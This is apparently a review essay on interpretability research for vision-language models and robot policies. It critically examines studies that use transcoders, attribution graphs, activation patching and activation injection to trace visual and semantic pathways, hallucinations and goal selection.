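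A feature that responds to both images and text can mean different things in each. Liao and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. In their ordinary autoencoders, the two meanings agreed for only about 30% of the features that had a meaning in both modalities. Counting all of these features as shared would greatly overstate how many concepts the modalities have in common.

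Even when a feature means the same thing in images and text, the model may use it differently in each. In circuit experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that the components that processed an image could not replace those that processed the equivalent text. A model could have one "red" feature for both and still pass it to different components depending on whether it came from an image or text. One can test for shared use by changing the feature by the same amount in an image run and a matching text run, then checking whether the answers change in the same way.

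A feature's label also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. A larger dictionary gives the autoencoder more room to split concepts, a stronger sparsity penalty merges them, and a different random seed can produce different features. A label is more credible if it stays the same under these changes, but it still describes only one layer, whereas a reasoning stream runs through many. Showing that a feature belongs to a visual stream requires evidence about which earlier features activate it and which later features it affects.

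## Tracing visual and semantic pathways in Gemma 3

An attribution graph maps how features in different layers affect one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the current version of the method for language models at Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended it to Gemma-3-4B, an adapter model whose language model has 34 layers. The second paper concludes that visual content and semantic content, the kind that a word such as "Mars" carries, stay in separate streams until deep in the network. It bases this conclusion on a handful of manually assembled circuits.

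### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

It is hard to follow a feature through a feed-forward block because a feature usually involves a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this problem with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output:

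$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which is added to the hidden state in proportion to how strongly the feature activates. TopK keeps only the strongest features at each position, here 48.

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder per layer on 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 pictures paired with questions. They tried dictionaries with 32, 64 and 128 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. The 64-times dictionary has about 164,000 features per layer.

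The prediction is never perfect, so the method keeps track of the remainder,

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x),$$

and gives it a node of its own in the graph. An error node has outgoing links but no incoming ones. It shows that something the transcoder missed affected the answer, but not what it was or where it came from.

### A graph with three nodes

The other nodes are the input vectors (including those from the image encoder), the active features at each layer and position, and the most likely output tokens. To calculate the links, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in this particular run. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then linear, and the attribution from source $s$ to target $t$ is

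$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight. The matrix $J$ describes how a vector added at the source's layer and position passes through the frozen attention and the running total to the target's layer and position.

Suppose that the hidden state has two dimensions and a feature for "reddish disc" is active at an image position with strength 2. Its decoder vector is $(1, 0)$, so the transcoder predicts $(2, 0)$. The block's real output is $(2.2, 1.0)$, which leaves an error of $(0.2, 1.0)$. An attention head copies half of whatever is at that position to a text position, where a "Mars" feature has the encoder vector $(1, 0.6)$. The two attributions are

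$$A_{\text{disc} \to \text{Mars}} = 2 \times 0.5 \times (1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.6) = 1.0,$$

$$A_{\text{error} \to \text{Mars}} = 0.5 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 1.0 \times 0.6) = 0.4.$$

If nothing else reaches the "Mars" feature, its activation is exactly the sum, 1.4. The disc explains 1.0 of this, and the other 0.4 comes from the error node. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose software library *circuit-tracer* Yang and colleagues adapted, warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. Yang and colleagues don't report how much of the flow in their graphs starts there.

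The sum is exact only for the run that produced it. If you remove the disc feature, the graph predicts that the "Mars" activation will fall to 0.4. But the head may have attended to that position because of the disc. If removing the disc also lowers the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.2, the activation is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ instead. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph accounts for the information that moved between positions, but not for why the model moved it. This matters for separating streams because image information can reach the text positions only through attention. The graph can show that "Mars" came from the picture, but not why the text position attended to the planet rather than the background.

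### From a graph to a circuit

Even a pruned graph can have up to about 2,000 features, which people have to interpret. For each feature, Yang and colleagues collected the images and texts that activate it most. Text is easy to read this way, but an image position is harder because it summarises a whole region of the picture and the image encoder has already mixed in information from elsewhere. The team therefore mapped the encoder's attention, though they admit that these maps sometimes fail to highlight the relevant region.

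Experts then grouped features with similar roles by hand and added up the attributions between groups to produce the circuit shown in the paper. Two experts might group the same graph differently, and Yang and colleagues do not report checking whether experts agreed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that would reduce this manual work.

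Computing one graph for a simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on an H100, a high-end GPU. Finding what roughly 1,000 features in the graph respond to takes another 20 GPU-hours. Training the transcoders took eight of these GPUs about 60 hours, or 480 GPU-hours. If no features recurred, labelling the graphs for 100 pictures would take around 2,000 GPU-hours before any grouping. This compute requirement explains why the paper relies on case studies, which may not be representative.

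### When the two pathways meet

Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and semantic content appear only from about layer 20, and that earlier layers are mostly specific to one modality. In their clearest example, the circuit for Mars, a feature for planets in general leads to more specific visual features, which lead to a single feature that covers both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". This last feature contributes most to the answer.

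The layer 20 estimate is based on an impression from a few graphs. The paper doesn't report how many combined features each layer has, which could be measured by checking every feature against the same images and texts. Yang and colleagues hadn't analysed all the features because of the cost. They also found many more dead features (ones that almost never activate) in the early layers, and say they lack a good method for extracting what those layers represent. The early layers could therefore contain combined features that the transcoders missed or split by modality.

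One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the pattern. A picture of an incomplete sum activated a lower-layer feature for numbers from 0 to 5, and the paper interprets this as a sign that simple content may converge earlier.

Elsewhere, they place the integration of visual information around layer 15. Transcoders trained on images and text left less variance unexplained than transcoders trained on text alone, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. But they tested each set on its own kind of data. The lower error may only mean that captioned photographs are easier to reconstruct than general text, so it is weak evidence of where the model integrates visual information.

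Yang and colleagues cite unexpected associations as evidence of a separate visual pathway. A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, and a picture of Mars with no spacecraft in it activated features for rockets and space shuttles. The paper describes these associations as independent of semantics. That is plausible for the sea lion, which looks like a sea otter. But Mars doesn't look like a space shuttle, and the two are connected because people send spacecraft to planets. The features may respond mainly to pictures and still represent something semantic, so they are weak evidence of a purely visual pathway.

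### Sums and fingers

When Gemma 3 was given a picture of "1 + 2", its middle layers contained visual features for the number 3. One responded to charts, roughly at the 3 on the axis, and another to objects in groups of three. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the sum "within visual space". In the appendix, however, they hypothesise that the addition takes place among semantic features for mathematics in the middle and upper layers. They also say it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. The visual features for 3 could have appeared because another part of the model had already worked out the answer.

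When the model is given an image of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", it incorrectly answers 5, and its score for 6 is no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph contains a direct path from the image to a visual feature that represents a hand together with the number five, and from there to the answer. The model seems to recognise a hand and infer the usual number of fingers without counting them.

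The paper's main text says that the model suppressed the visual features for six, while the appendix says that the graph contained no feature for six. Yang and colleagues suspect that the image encoder didn't represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the language model didn't use it.

The graph can't show which of these explanations is right. It traces only the most likely tokens, as many as needed to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, and pruning removes features with little influence on them. If nearly all the probability went to 5, features that support 6 could be active and still be missing from the graph. The library can also trace the difference between two tokens' scores, so a graph of the score for 6 minus the score for 5 would be a better place to look. A probe on the encoder's output could show whether the finger count reaches the language model at all.

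### Turning Mars into Earth

Attributions only describe one run, so Yang and colleagues also changed features and observed the result. To give feature $i$ a new value $v$, they add the difference along its decoder vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z_i)\, d_i.$$

Gemma 3 processed pictures of Mars and Earth in separate runs, each with the words "This is the planet". In the Mars run, suppressing the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activating the visual features found in the Earth run changed the later features and the final answer to Earth.

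This is the best evidence in the paper that the labels are meaningful, because features identified from one picture had the predicted effect on another. It shows that the Earth features are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the Mars features are necessary, since the experiment combined both changes and didn't test suppressing Mars alone. The paper also gives no success rate over many pairs of pictures and no comparison with equally strong changes to other features.

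The experiment also used the replacement model, in which transcoders replace the feed-forward blocks. If that model leaves out the transcoders' errors, the "Mars" activation in the toy graph starts at 1.0 instead of 1.4, and removing the disc reduces it to zero, so the disc wrongly appears to be the only cause. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer language model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, after easy prompts were excluded. Yang and colleagues don't report a match rate for Gemma. Adding the errors back makes the two models agree exactly on a given prompt, but they may still use different mechanisms and respond differently to a change. Repeating the Mars experiment in the original model would show whether the result depends on the replacement.

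Their graphs also contain many near-duplicate visual features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) explains that similar features often appear in several layers, so one concept takes up several nodes. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication by letting a feature contribute to the outputs of all later blocks, but it is much larger. With 34 layers and the same number of features, it would need 595 decoder matrices instead of 34.

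It may not be a complete solution for images either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder performed similarly in a vision transformer, and that both did worse when they replaced the blocks in all layers at all positions.

Yang and colleagues studied only Gemma 3, so the streams may merge in a different order in other models. They suspect that bidirectional attention among Gemma 3's image positions complicated the tracing.

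### Tracing captions back to the picture

Two studies from May 2026 look at errors more systematically. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders for Gemma-3-4B, with 40,960 features per layer, of which 64 were active at a time. They wanted to know which parts of a photograph lead the model to write a particular word in a caption. For each image position, they add up

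$$S = \sum_{\ell, i} z_{\ell,i}\,\big(d_{\ell,i} \cdot g_\ell\big),$$

where $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to the output of the feed-forward block in layer $\ell$. They then set the highest-scoring one, five or ten image positions to zero and measure how much the word's probability falls.

They report that transcoders pick out more relevant positions than sparse autoencoders do, and that removing these positions has a larger effect. They show this with individual captions and give no averages.

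A large difference is surprising given the formula. Within a layer, the sum of $z_i d_i$ over all features is the reconstructed block output minus a constant, $\hat{y} - b$. The layer's score is therefore $(\hat{y} - b) \cdot g$, whatever the individual features are. Damianos and colleagues trained transcoders and autoencoders to reconstruct the same outputs, and the two left similar shares of the variance unexplained, 4.9% and 4.8% respectively. If the aggregation is a plain sum, the two rankings can differ only because of the constants and the remaining errors. The comparison therefore doesn't show that transcoders separate the computation into better parts.

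The control paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top positions changed almost nothing, but that should be true of any positions when the answer doesn't depend on the picture, so this result mostly confirms that the model didn't use the picture. The graphs are more informative here because they contained hardly any links from the image to the answer.

The second part of the study tests whether the shape of the graph differs when the model hallucinates. It uses 150 answers from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled 50 answers correct and 100 hallucinated. The table gives the average of each measure.

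| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes along a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Token positions between a path's two ends | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy (how evenly activation spreads over features) | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of activation in the strongest feature | 0.050 | 0.053 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. A classifier using all five measures reached an AUC of 0.68, which is the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Guessing should give 0.5, but the paper's random baseline scored 0.55, so the classifier's real advantage is small. The distance between positions influenced the classifier most, but it may simply depend on the length of the question and answer, which Damianos and colleagues don't control for.

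The paths themselves also say little about intermediate steps. With about three nodes across 32 layers, a typical link jumps over some 15 layers.

Damianos and colleagues concede that their features don't each have a single meaning, because only 4 of the 40,960 were active for just one token. This is a strict test, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "dogs" and "puppy". The 45 features that were active for all 2,413 tokens are a more serious problem for assigning features to a visual or a semantic stream.

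### Grounding and hallucination pathways in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching instead of transcoders, which let them compare five models. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied value vectors at image positions.) They used questions from the hardest version of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. In this version, the missing objects are ones that often occur with those shown. A model hallucinates when it answers "yes" about an object that isn't there.

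They added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, and then restored the clean output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time. If $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, the block's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}.$$

They divided each block's effect by the total effect of the noise, then compared the results for correct and hallucinated answers. Blocks with a larger effect on correct answers form the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers form the "hallucination pathway". A block was included only if the difference was statistically significant and exceeded 0.3 standard deviations. Unlike an attribution graph, each pathway is only a set of blocks, because the method doesn't test whether one block passes information to another.

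All five models had both kinds of block, but the similarity across models is otherwise limited. Liu and colleagues report that hallucination blocks tend to be in the early layers and at the two ends of the network, and grounding blocks in the middle and late layers. They found no significant difference in this pattern between any two of the four models they compared, but with only 26 to 48 blocks per model, their test could easily have missed one.

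The strongest blocks in some models are clear exceptions to the usual order. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the top three grounding blocks are 3 to 31% of the way through the network and the top three hallucination blocks are 18 to 49% of the way through, so the order is roughly reversed. In Qwen3-VL, the strongest grounding block is in the first layer. Layer-by-layer correlations between whole profiles ranged from −0.33 to 0.24. The two InternVL3 models, which differ in size, were no more alike than models from different families.

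Liu and colleagues also found that restoring a grounding block helped the correct answer in cases the model had originally answered correctly and hurt it in cases where the model had hallucinated. They suggest that expectations from language had redirected the visual evidence. A simpler explanation is that the block carries the model's interpretation of the picture, whether or not it is accurate. Restoring the block moves the noisy run towards the original answer, which is right in the correct cases and wrong in the hallucinated ones. The question's words were also intact in the noisy run, so any expectation purely from language was already present. The harmful effect may therefore come from a misread picture.

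Their evidence that each pathway is redundant has a similar weakness. The combined effect of a pathway's blocks was on average about a third of the sum of their individual effects, ignoring signs. But this gap can arise without redundancy when blocks have opposite effects, as some do in both pathways. For example, two independent blocks with effects of +3 and −2 have a combined effect of +1, but their effects add up to 5 when signs are ignored.

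To test the hallucination pathway causally, the researchers reduced the outputs of its blocks to a quarter in Qwen3-VL and to half in the other models. In LLaVA, they changed only the ten strongest blocks. The last column of the table isn't in the paper, but it follows from the published accuracies if the answer to half of the questions is "yes".

| Model | Grounding blocks | Hallucination blocks | Wrongly answers "yes" | Correctly answers "yes" |
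|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 12 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 18 | 30 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 11 | 20 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 21 | 6 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 29 | 16 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations fell by 40 to 76% while accuracy fell by at most two points. The intervention mostly made the models answer "no" more often, so they also missed more objects that were present, and accuracy barely changed. In Llama-3.2-Vision, wrong "yes" answers fell by 14 points and correct ones by about the same amount. Scaling random blocks didn't have this effect in the three models tested, so the chosen blocks matter, but they may control a general tendency to say "yes" rather than a mechanism for hallucination.

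(Some of the rates are also odd. With 400 held-out questions, half of them about missing objects, a rate of 18.4% is impossible, but it fits the full set of 500. That set includes the 100 questions used to choose the settings.)

The researchers describe a double dissociation because completely removing the grounding blocks reduced accuracy to chance. But this compares removing the grounding blocks with only partly suppressing the hallucination blocks. When they halved the grounding blocks in InternVL3-14B, accuracy rose slightly and hallucinations fell from 20% to 8% on the 100 selection questions. The drop is only from ten errors to four, but it looks much like the effect of halving the hallucination blocks.

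Without further tuning, the same intervention reduced hallucinations about relations between objects by 36 to 47% in three models on AMBER, another benchmark. The correct answer to every AMBER question used was "no", so a model could also improve its score just by answering "no" more often. The intervention had little effect on questions about objects' attributes in three of the five models, which counts against a uniform shift towards "no". Adding AMBER questions whose answer is "yes" would show how much of the improvement comes from better use of the image.

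## Models built or trained to keep pathways apart

When a model processes everything in the same layers, researchers have to look for the boundaries between streams after training, but some models have a boundary in their design. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into a robot's movements. In many of these policies, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate module with its own weights, called an action expert, produces the movements. This separation should make it easier to tell which computation chose the goal and which planned the movement, but the modules exchange a lot of information, and the experiments that compare them are easy to misread.

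### Five robot policies

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five policies with 450 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of them have separate modules:

- π0.5 combines a vision-language model called PaliGemma with an 18-layer action expert that attends to PaliGemma's positions in every layer.
- SmolVLA has a smaller vision-language model, and its expert attends to that model in every other layer.
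- GR00T N1.5 has a frozen vision-language model, four layers that process its output further, and a 16-layer action module.

OpenVLA-OFT runs images, instructions and movements through one language model. X-VLA encodes images and instructions first, but Grant and colleagues count it as having a single pathway. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects.

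Modules with separate weights can still share information. The π0.5 expert can take in information from the images and the instruction in its first layer, so its hidden states may come from either. Experiments are needed to show whether modules that occupy separate parts of the network also perform separate functions.

### Injecting one task into another

Patching normally changes a single run of a model. A robot policy runs again and again as the arm moves, so Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole episodes and called the method activation injection:

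1. Let the policy complete task A, and record the hidden states at the chosen layers every time it runs.
2. Start task B, with the scene and the instruction for B.
3. Every time the policy runs, overwrite its hidden states with those from the same step of task A. In π0.5, this applies to the last two layers of the expert and to all 50 action positions, which represent the next 50 movements.
4. Let the rest of the computation finish, carry out the movements, and continue until the recording ends.

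To see which task the robot follows, they compare each movement $a_t$ with the movements $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

The override rate is the share of steps with $\Delta_t > 0.05$, after excluding near-ties (steps with $\Delta_t$ between −0.05 and 0.05). The table also gives rates that include near-ties and rates based on the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the policy's output.

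| Policy | By action, near-ties excluded | By action, near-ties included | By velocity, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

For X-VLA, 60% of steps are near-ties, so the 99.8% describes only the other 40%. Since 99.8% of 40% is 39.9%, almost the same as the rate with near-ties included, hardly any near-ties leaned towards task A. For GR00T, the override looks moderate or almost absent depending on the measure, although the velocity figure covers only 180 of the 270 episodes.

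A rate of about 50% may not indicate any override. When Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, 45.5% of 200 episodes were closer to task A, about what one would expect from aimless movement.

The score also depends more on the general direction of task A's movements than on their order. When the researchers shuffled A's recorded steps, the override rate in π0.5 was still 87%, compared with 100% in the original order. Comparing the shapes of whole paths gives lower figures. On a set of tasks with different goals in one scene, 91% of the paths were closer to A's path than to B's. On long tasks, 46% were, based on only 24 episodes.

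### What a replay can show

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies on "coordinate-bound" motor programs, which send the arm to a fixed place in the workspace instead of to the object. This would explain why such policies often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. But the injection overwrites the last layers at every action position, leaving almost nothing that could react to the new scene.

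An appendix to the paper makes this explicit. The π0.5 expert generates movements by flow matching. It starts from random noise $\varepsilon$ and predicts a series of changes that turn the noise into a plan. In the recorded run, these changes add up to $a_A - \varepsilon_A$, where $a_A$ is the plan for task A. If the injection forces the same changes on a run that starts from different noise $\varepsilon_B$, the result is

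$$\varepsilon_B + (a_A - \varepsilon_A) = a_A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A).$$

With the same starting noise, the injected policy outputs exactly $a_A$, which Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. The injection is then equivalent to replaying recorded motor commands, so it would send the arm to the old position even if the policy could locate every object perfectly by sight.

The main simulations didn't reuse the noise. In two test draws, this shifted the output by 2.18 and 3.73, while the plan had a length of only 1.03. The arm therefore follows task A only loosely. In a smaller experiment with 35 episodes, full injection gave movements with an average cosine of 0.55 to task A and 0.15 to task B. So the 99.6% figure means that the movements resembled A more than B, not that they reproduced A's trajectory.

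The researchers did reuse the noise in a test on a physical UR10e arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and injected one of two tasks (stacking blocks or putting a soft toy in a bowl) while the instruction asked for the other. The table shows how often the arm carried out the injected task.

| Condition | Blocks injected, toy requested | Toy injected, blocks requested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
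| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight unsuccessful toy trials, the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The controls show that the content of the activations matters, which must be true if the activations encode the recorded commands.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and usually closed on empty air. Without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates therefore belong to the injected program. The intact policy could evidently use the camera images to find the object, which counts against describing its normal behaviour as coordinate binding.

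π0.5 is still brittle, and its success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% in LIBERO-PRO, a separate benchmark that changes the positions of objects. Injecting only into the early layers of the expert would be a better way to find the cause, because the later layers could still attend to the new scene. If the arm still went to the old position, the early layers would have to be passing on its coordinates.

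### Which module holds the goal

The 52.1% override rate for SmolVLA is the average of two experiments, one with injection into the action expert (78.6%) and one with injection into the vision-language model (25.6%). The action expert experiment is the closer match to the π0.5 experiment, so using the average exaggerates the difference between the two policies.

When hidden states from task A were injected into the expert, the arm reached for the wrong places; when they were injected into the vision-language model, the arm mostly stalled until time ran out. Grant and colleagues infer that the vision-language model selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. But if the vision-language model selects the goal, injecting task A's hidden states into it should make the robot attempt task A.

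Because of SmolVLA's code, the researchers could overwrite only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in this experiment, not whole hidden states. They later found that these outputs don't carry the instruction in the early layers, so the 25.6% may come from an injection that left out the instruction.

That later experiment is better evidence about goals. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that allowed several tasks. They then added the average difference between hidden states with the real instruction and hidden states with the filler, at the instruction's positions in the vision-language model. In π0.5, a single direction at one early layer was enough:

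| Input to π0.5 | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |

When each instruction position received its own difference, GR00T completed the task in 93 of 100 episodes and SmolVLA in 26 of 50. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded, completing 8 of 30 episodes compared with 6 of 30 for the filler. So in several policies the vision-language side carries a signal that determines the goal, much as a task vector does in a language model. The researchers tested only tasks the policy could already do in the same scene, and never tested the signal against a competing instruction.

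This doesn't show that the expert lacks information about the goal. Grant and colleagues cite a 14-point gap in how well probes identify the goal (76.4% in PaliGemma and 62.6% in the expert), but they compare PaliGemma's best layer with the expert's last. At the last layer of each model, the gap is about 6 points, and at the first layer the expert is ahead by 64.0% to 56.4%.

A result about the "visual pathway" also depends on where the pathway's information came from. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of episodes on the tasks that share a scene. Injecting PaliGemma's hidden states from a successful run raised this to 80%, which Grant and colleagues present as evidence that vision dominates. But the injection may have restored the missing instruction, because the successful run had received the correct one and PaliGemma processes the instruction as well as the images.

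In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time from two modules, PaliGemma and the action expert. Removing a top-ranked feature lowered the success rate by at most 2.8 points in PaliGemma, but from 96.4% to between 0 and 15% in the action expert. Removing a random feature from the action expert lowered it by 0.7 to 23.4 points.

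Removing one PaliGemma feature leaves other traces of the instruction in place, so a small effect does not show that π0.5 hardly needs PaliGemma. Adding a goal direction to filler, by contrast, supplies something that was missing. The expert's features may also be very broad. At one layer, only about 150 of the 1,024 features ever activated, and an average of 64 were active at a time. Removing a feature that is active so often is likely to disturb many tasks, and Jin and colleagues interpret the collapse as general sensitivity.

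When one transformer handles both language and movement, there may be no clear boundary between the two. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) checked which vocabulary tokens each feed-forward neuron promotes in OpenVLA and π0. Tokens that stand for robot movements appeared in every layer, though most often in the last. Activating neurons associated with "fast" moved the simulated arm 28% further on average than activating those associated with "slow", so some of these associations influence behaviour. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large across settings.

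### Instructions in the hidden states and in behaviour

Removing the instruction shows how much a policy depends on it. The table gives success rates on two sets of LIBERO tasks, with the correct instruction and with an empty one. The Object tasks involve picking up different objects, and the Goal tasks all take place in the same scene.

| Policy | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
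| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – |

Without an instruction, the four policies tested nearly always fail when a scene allows several goals. On the Object tasks, the results range from almost no loss to complete failure, so "vision dominates language" is too simple.

A policy can need an instruction without following its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. Yet they report that a linear probe on the late layers could distinguish the kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so the information was in the hidden states but the policy didn't use it to refrain.

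What exactly the probe detected is less clear. It could recognise a negated prompt from the words "do not", without any representation of a prohibition. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also gives a policy little reason to learn what to do when told not to act. (Grant and colleagues attribute the 99% to every language-capable policy, but their table of probe results lists this test only for π0.5.)

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested smaller wording changes on π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7. Using 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks, they replaced words with synonyms, more general terms or the names of absent objects, swapped directions such as "left" and "right", or deleted the instruction. They then restored the original activations in the action module one layer at a time and measured how the error in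 the predicted movement changed.

Directional words had some of the largest effects in both policies. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had about the same effect as using a synonym. Grant and colleagues' behavioural results suggest that object names matter more than this, since naming the wrong object lowered GR00T N1.5's success rate on long tasks from 83% to 47%. The two studies used different versions of GR00T and different replacement words, and a single step of a demonstration may reveal little about whether the robot would finish the task.

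Wulff and Cangelosi relied mostly on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. The estimates correlated strongly with actual patching results in GR00T ($r = 0.946$) but not reliably in π0.5 ($r = 0.089$). For directional words in several π0.5 layers, the estimate was close to zero while actual patching changed the error by −0.05 to −0.35. By their formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activation reduced the error, as expected if the layer used the instruction. However, they treat large positive values as signs of language processing and suggest that negative ones reflect self-repair, so it is hard to tell from the estimates which layers help.

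They also found that swapping directions in GR00T greatly changed the predicted movement but barely changed the geometry of the hidden states. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs have similar hidden states before and after a change. It subtracts the average first, so if a new word adds the same vector to every hidden state, the measure shows no change. Such a shift could still steer the arm, so a stable geometry is weak evidence that a policy ignores a word.

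### Accurate reconstructions that break the robot

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, because they can reconstruct hidden states with little error and still lose information the robot needs. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the 50 action positions, reconstructed the average, and wrote the result back to every position. The reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance, but the average success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

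Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state is −1 at the first 25 positions, for "keep the gripper open", and +1 at the last 25, for "close it". The average is 0. An autoencoder that reconstructs this average as 0.02 has almost no error, but putting 0.02 at all 50 positions erases the order of the movements. The $R^2$ may well describe the average vector, which this autoencoder learned to rebuild. If so, it doesn't measure the loss of differences between positions.

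The five policies seem to react differently. The table shows success when the reconstruction replaces the hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Policy | Original | Each position reconstructed | Average of positions reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

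Even when each position is reconstructed separately, a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better behaviour. The normalised error was 0.008 in X-VLA and 0.018 in π0.5, yet X-VLA's success rate fell far more.

The latest version of the paper adds that much depends on how the result is written back. Let $m$ be the average over positions and $\hat{m}$ its reconstruction. Replacement sets every hidden state to $\hat{m}$. The alternative, which Grant and colleagues call a residual write-back, adds only the change to each original hidden state $h_i$. They give no formula for the averaged case, but their description fits

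$$h_i' = h_i + (\hat{m} - m).$$

In the gripper example, the positions now hold −0.98 and 1.02, so they keep their order. In one test per policy, each on a single setting, this raised success from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. There is no such result for π0.5. The recovery suggests that erasing the differences between positions causes the damage, and that the reconstructed average does little harm.

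It also casts doubt on the comparison between architectures, since some of the apparent difference may come from differences in procedure. Grant and colleagues state that all the averaged results in the table used replacement, but elsewhere they write that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averaging as long as the write-back is residual. If the table did use replacement, it is odd that replacement scored only 3.3% and 2.0% in the single tests.

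Jin and colleagues found the same gap without any averaging. In the original OpenVLA, which outputs movements as discrete tokens, their reconstructions explained 91.1 to 99.9% of the variance. Yet replacing the hidden states with these reconstructions at layers 0, 16 or 24 reduced success from 68.0% to nearly zero, and doing so at the last layer reduced it to 34.8%. In π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

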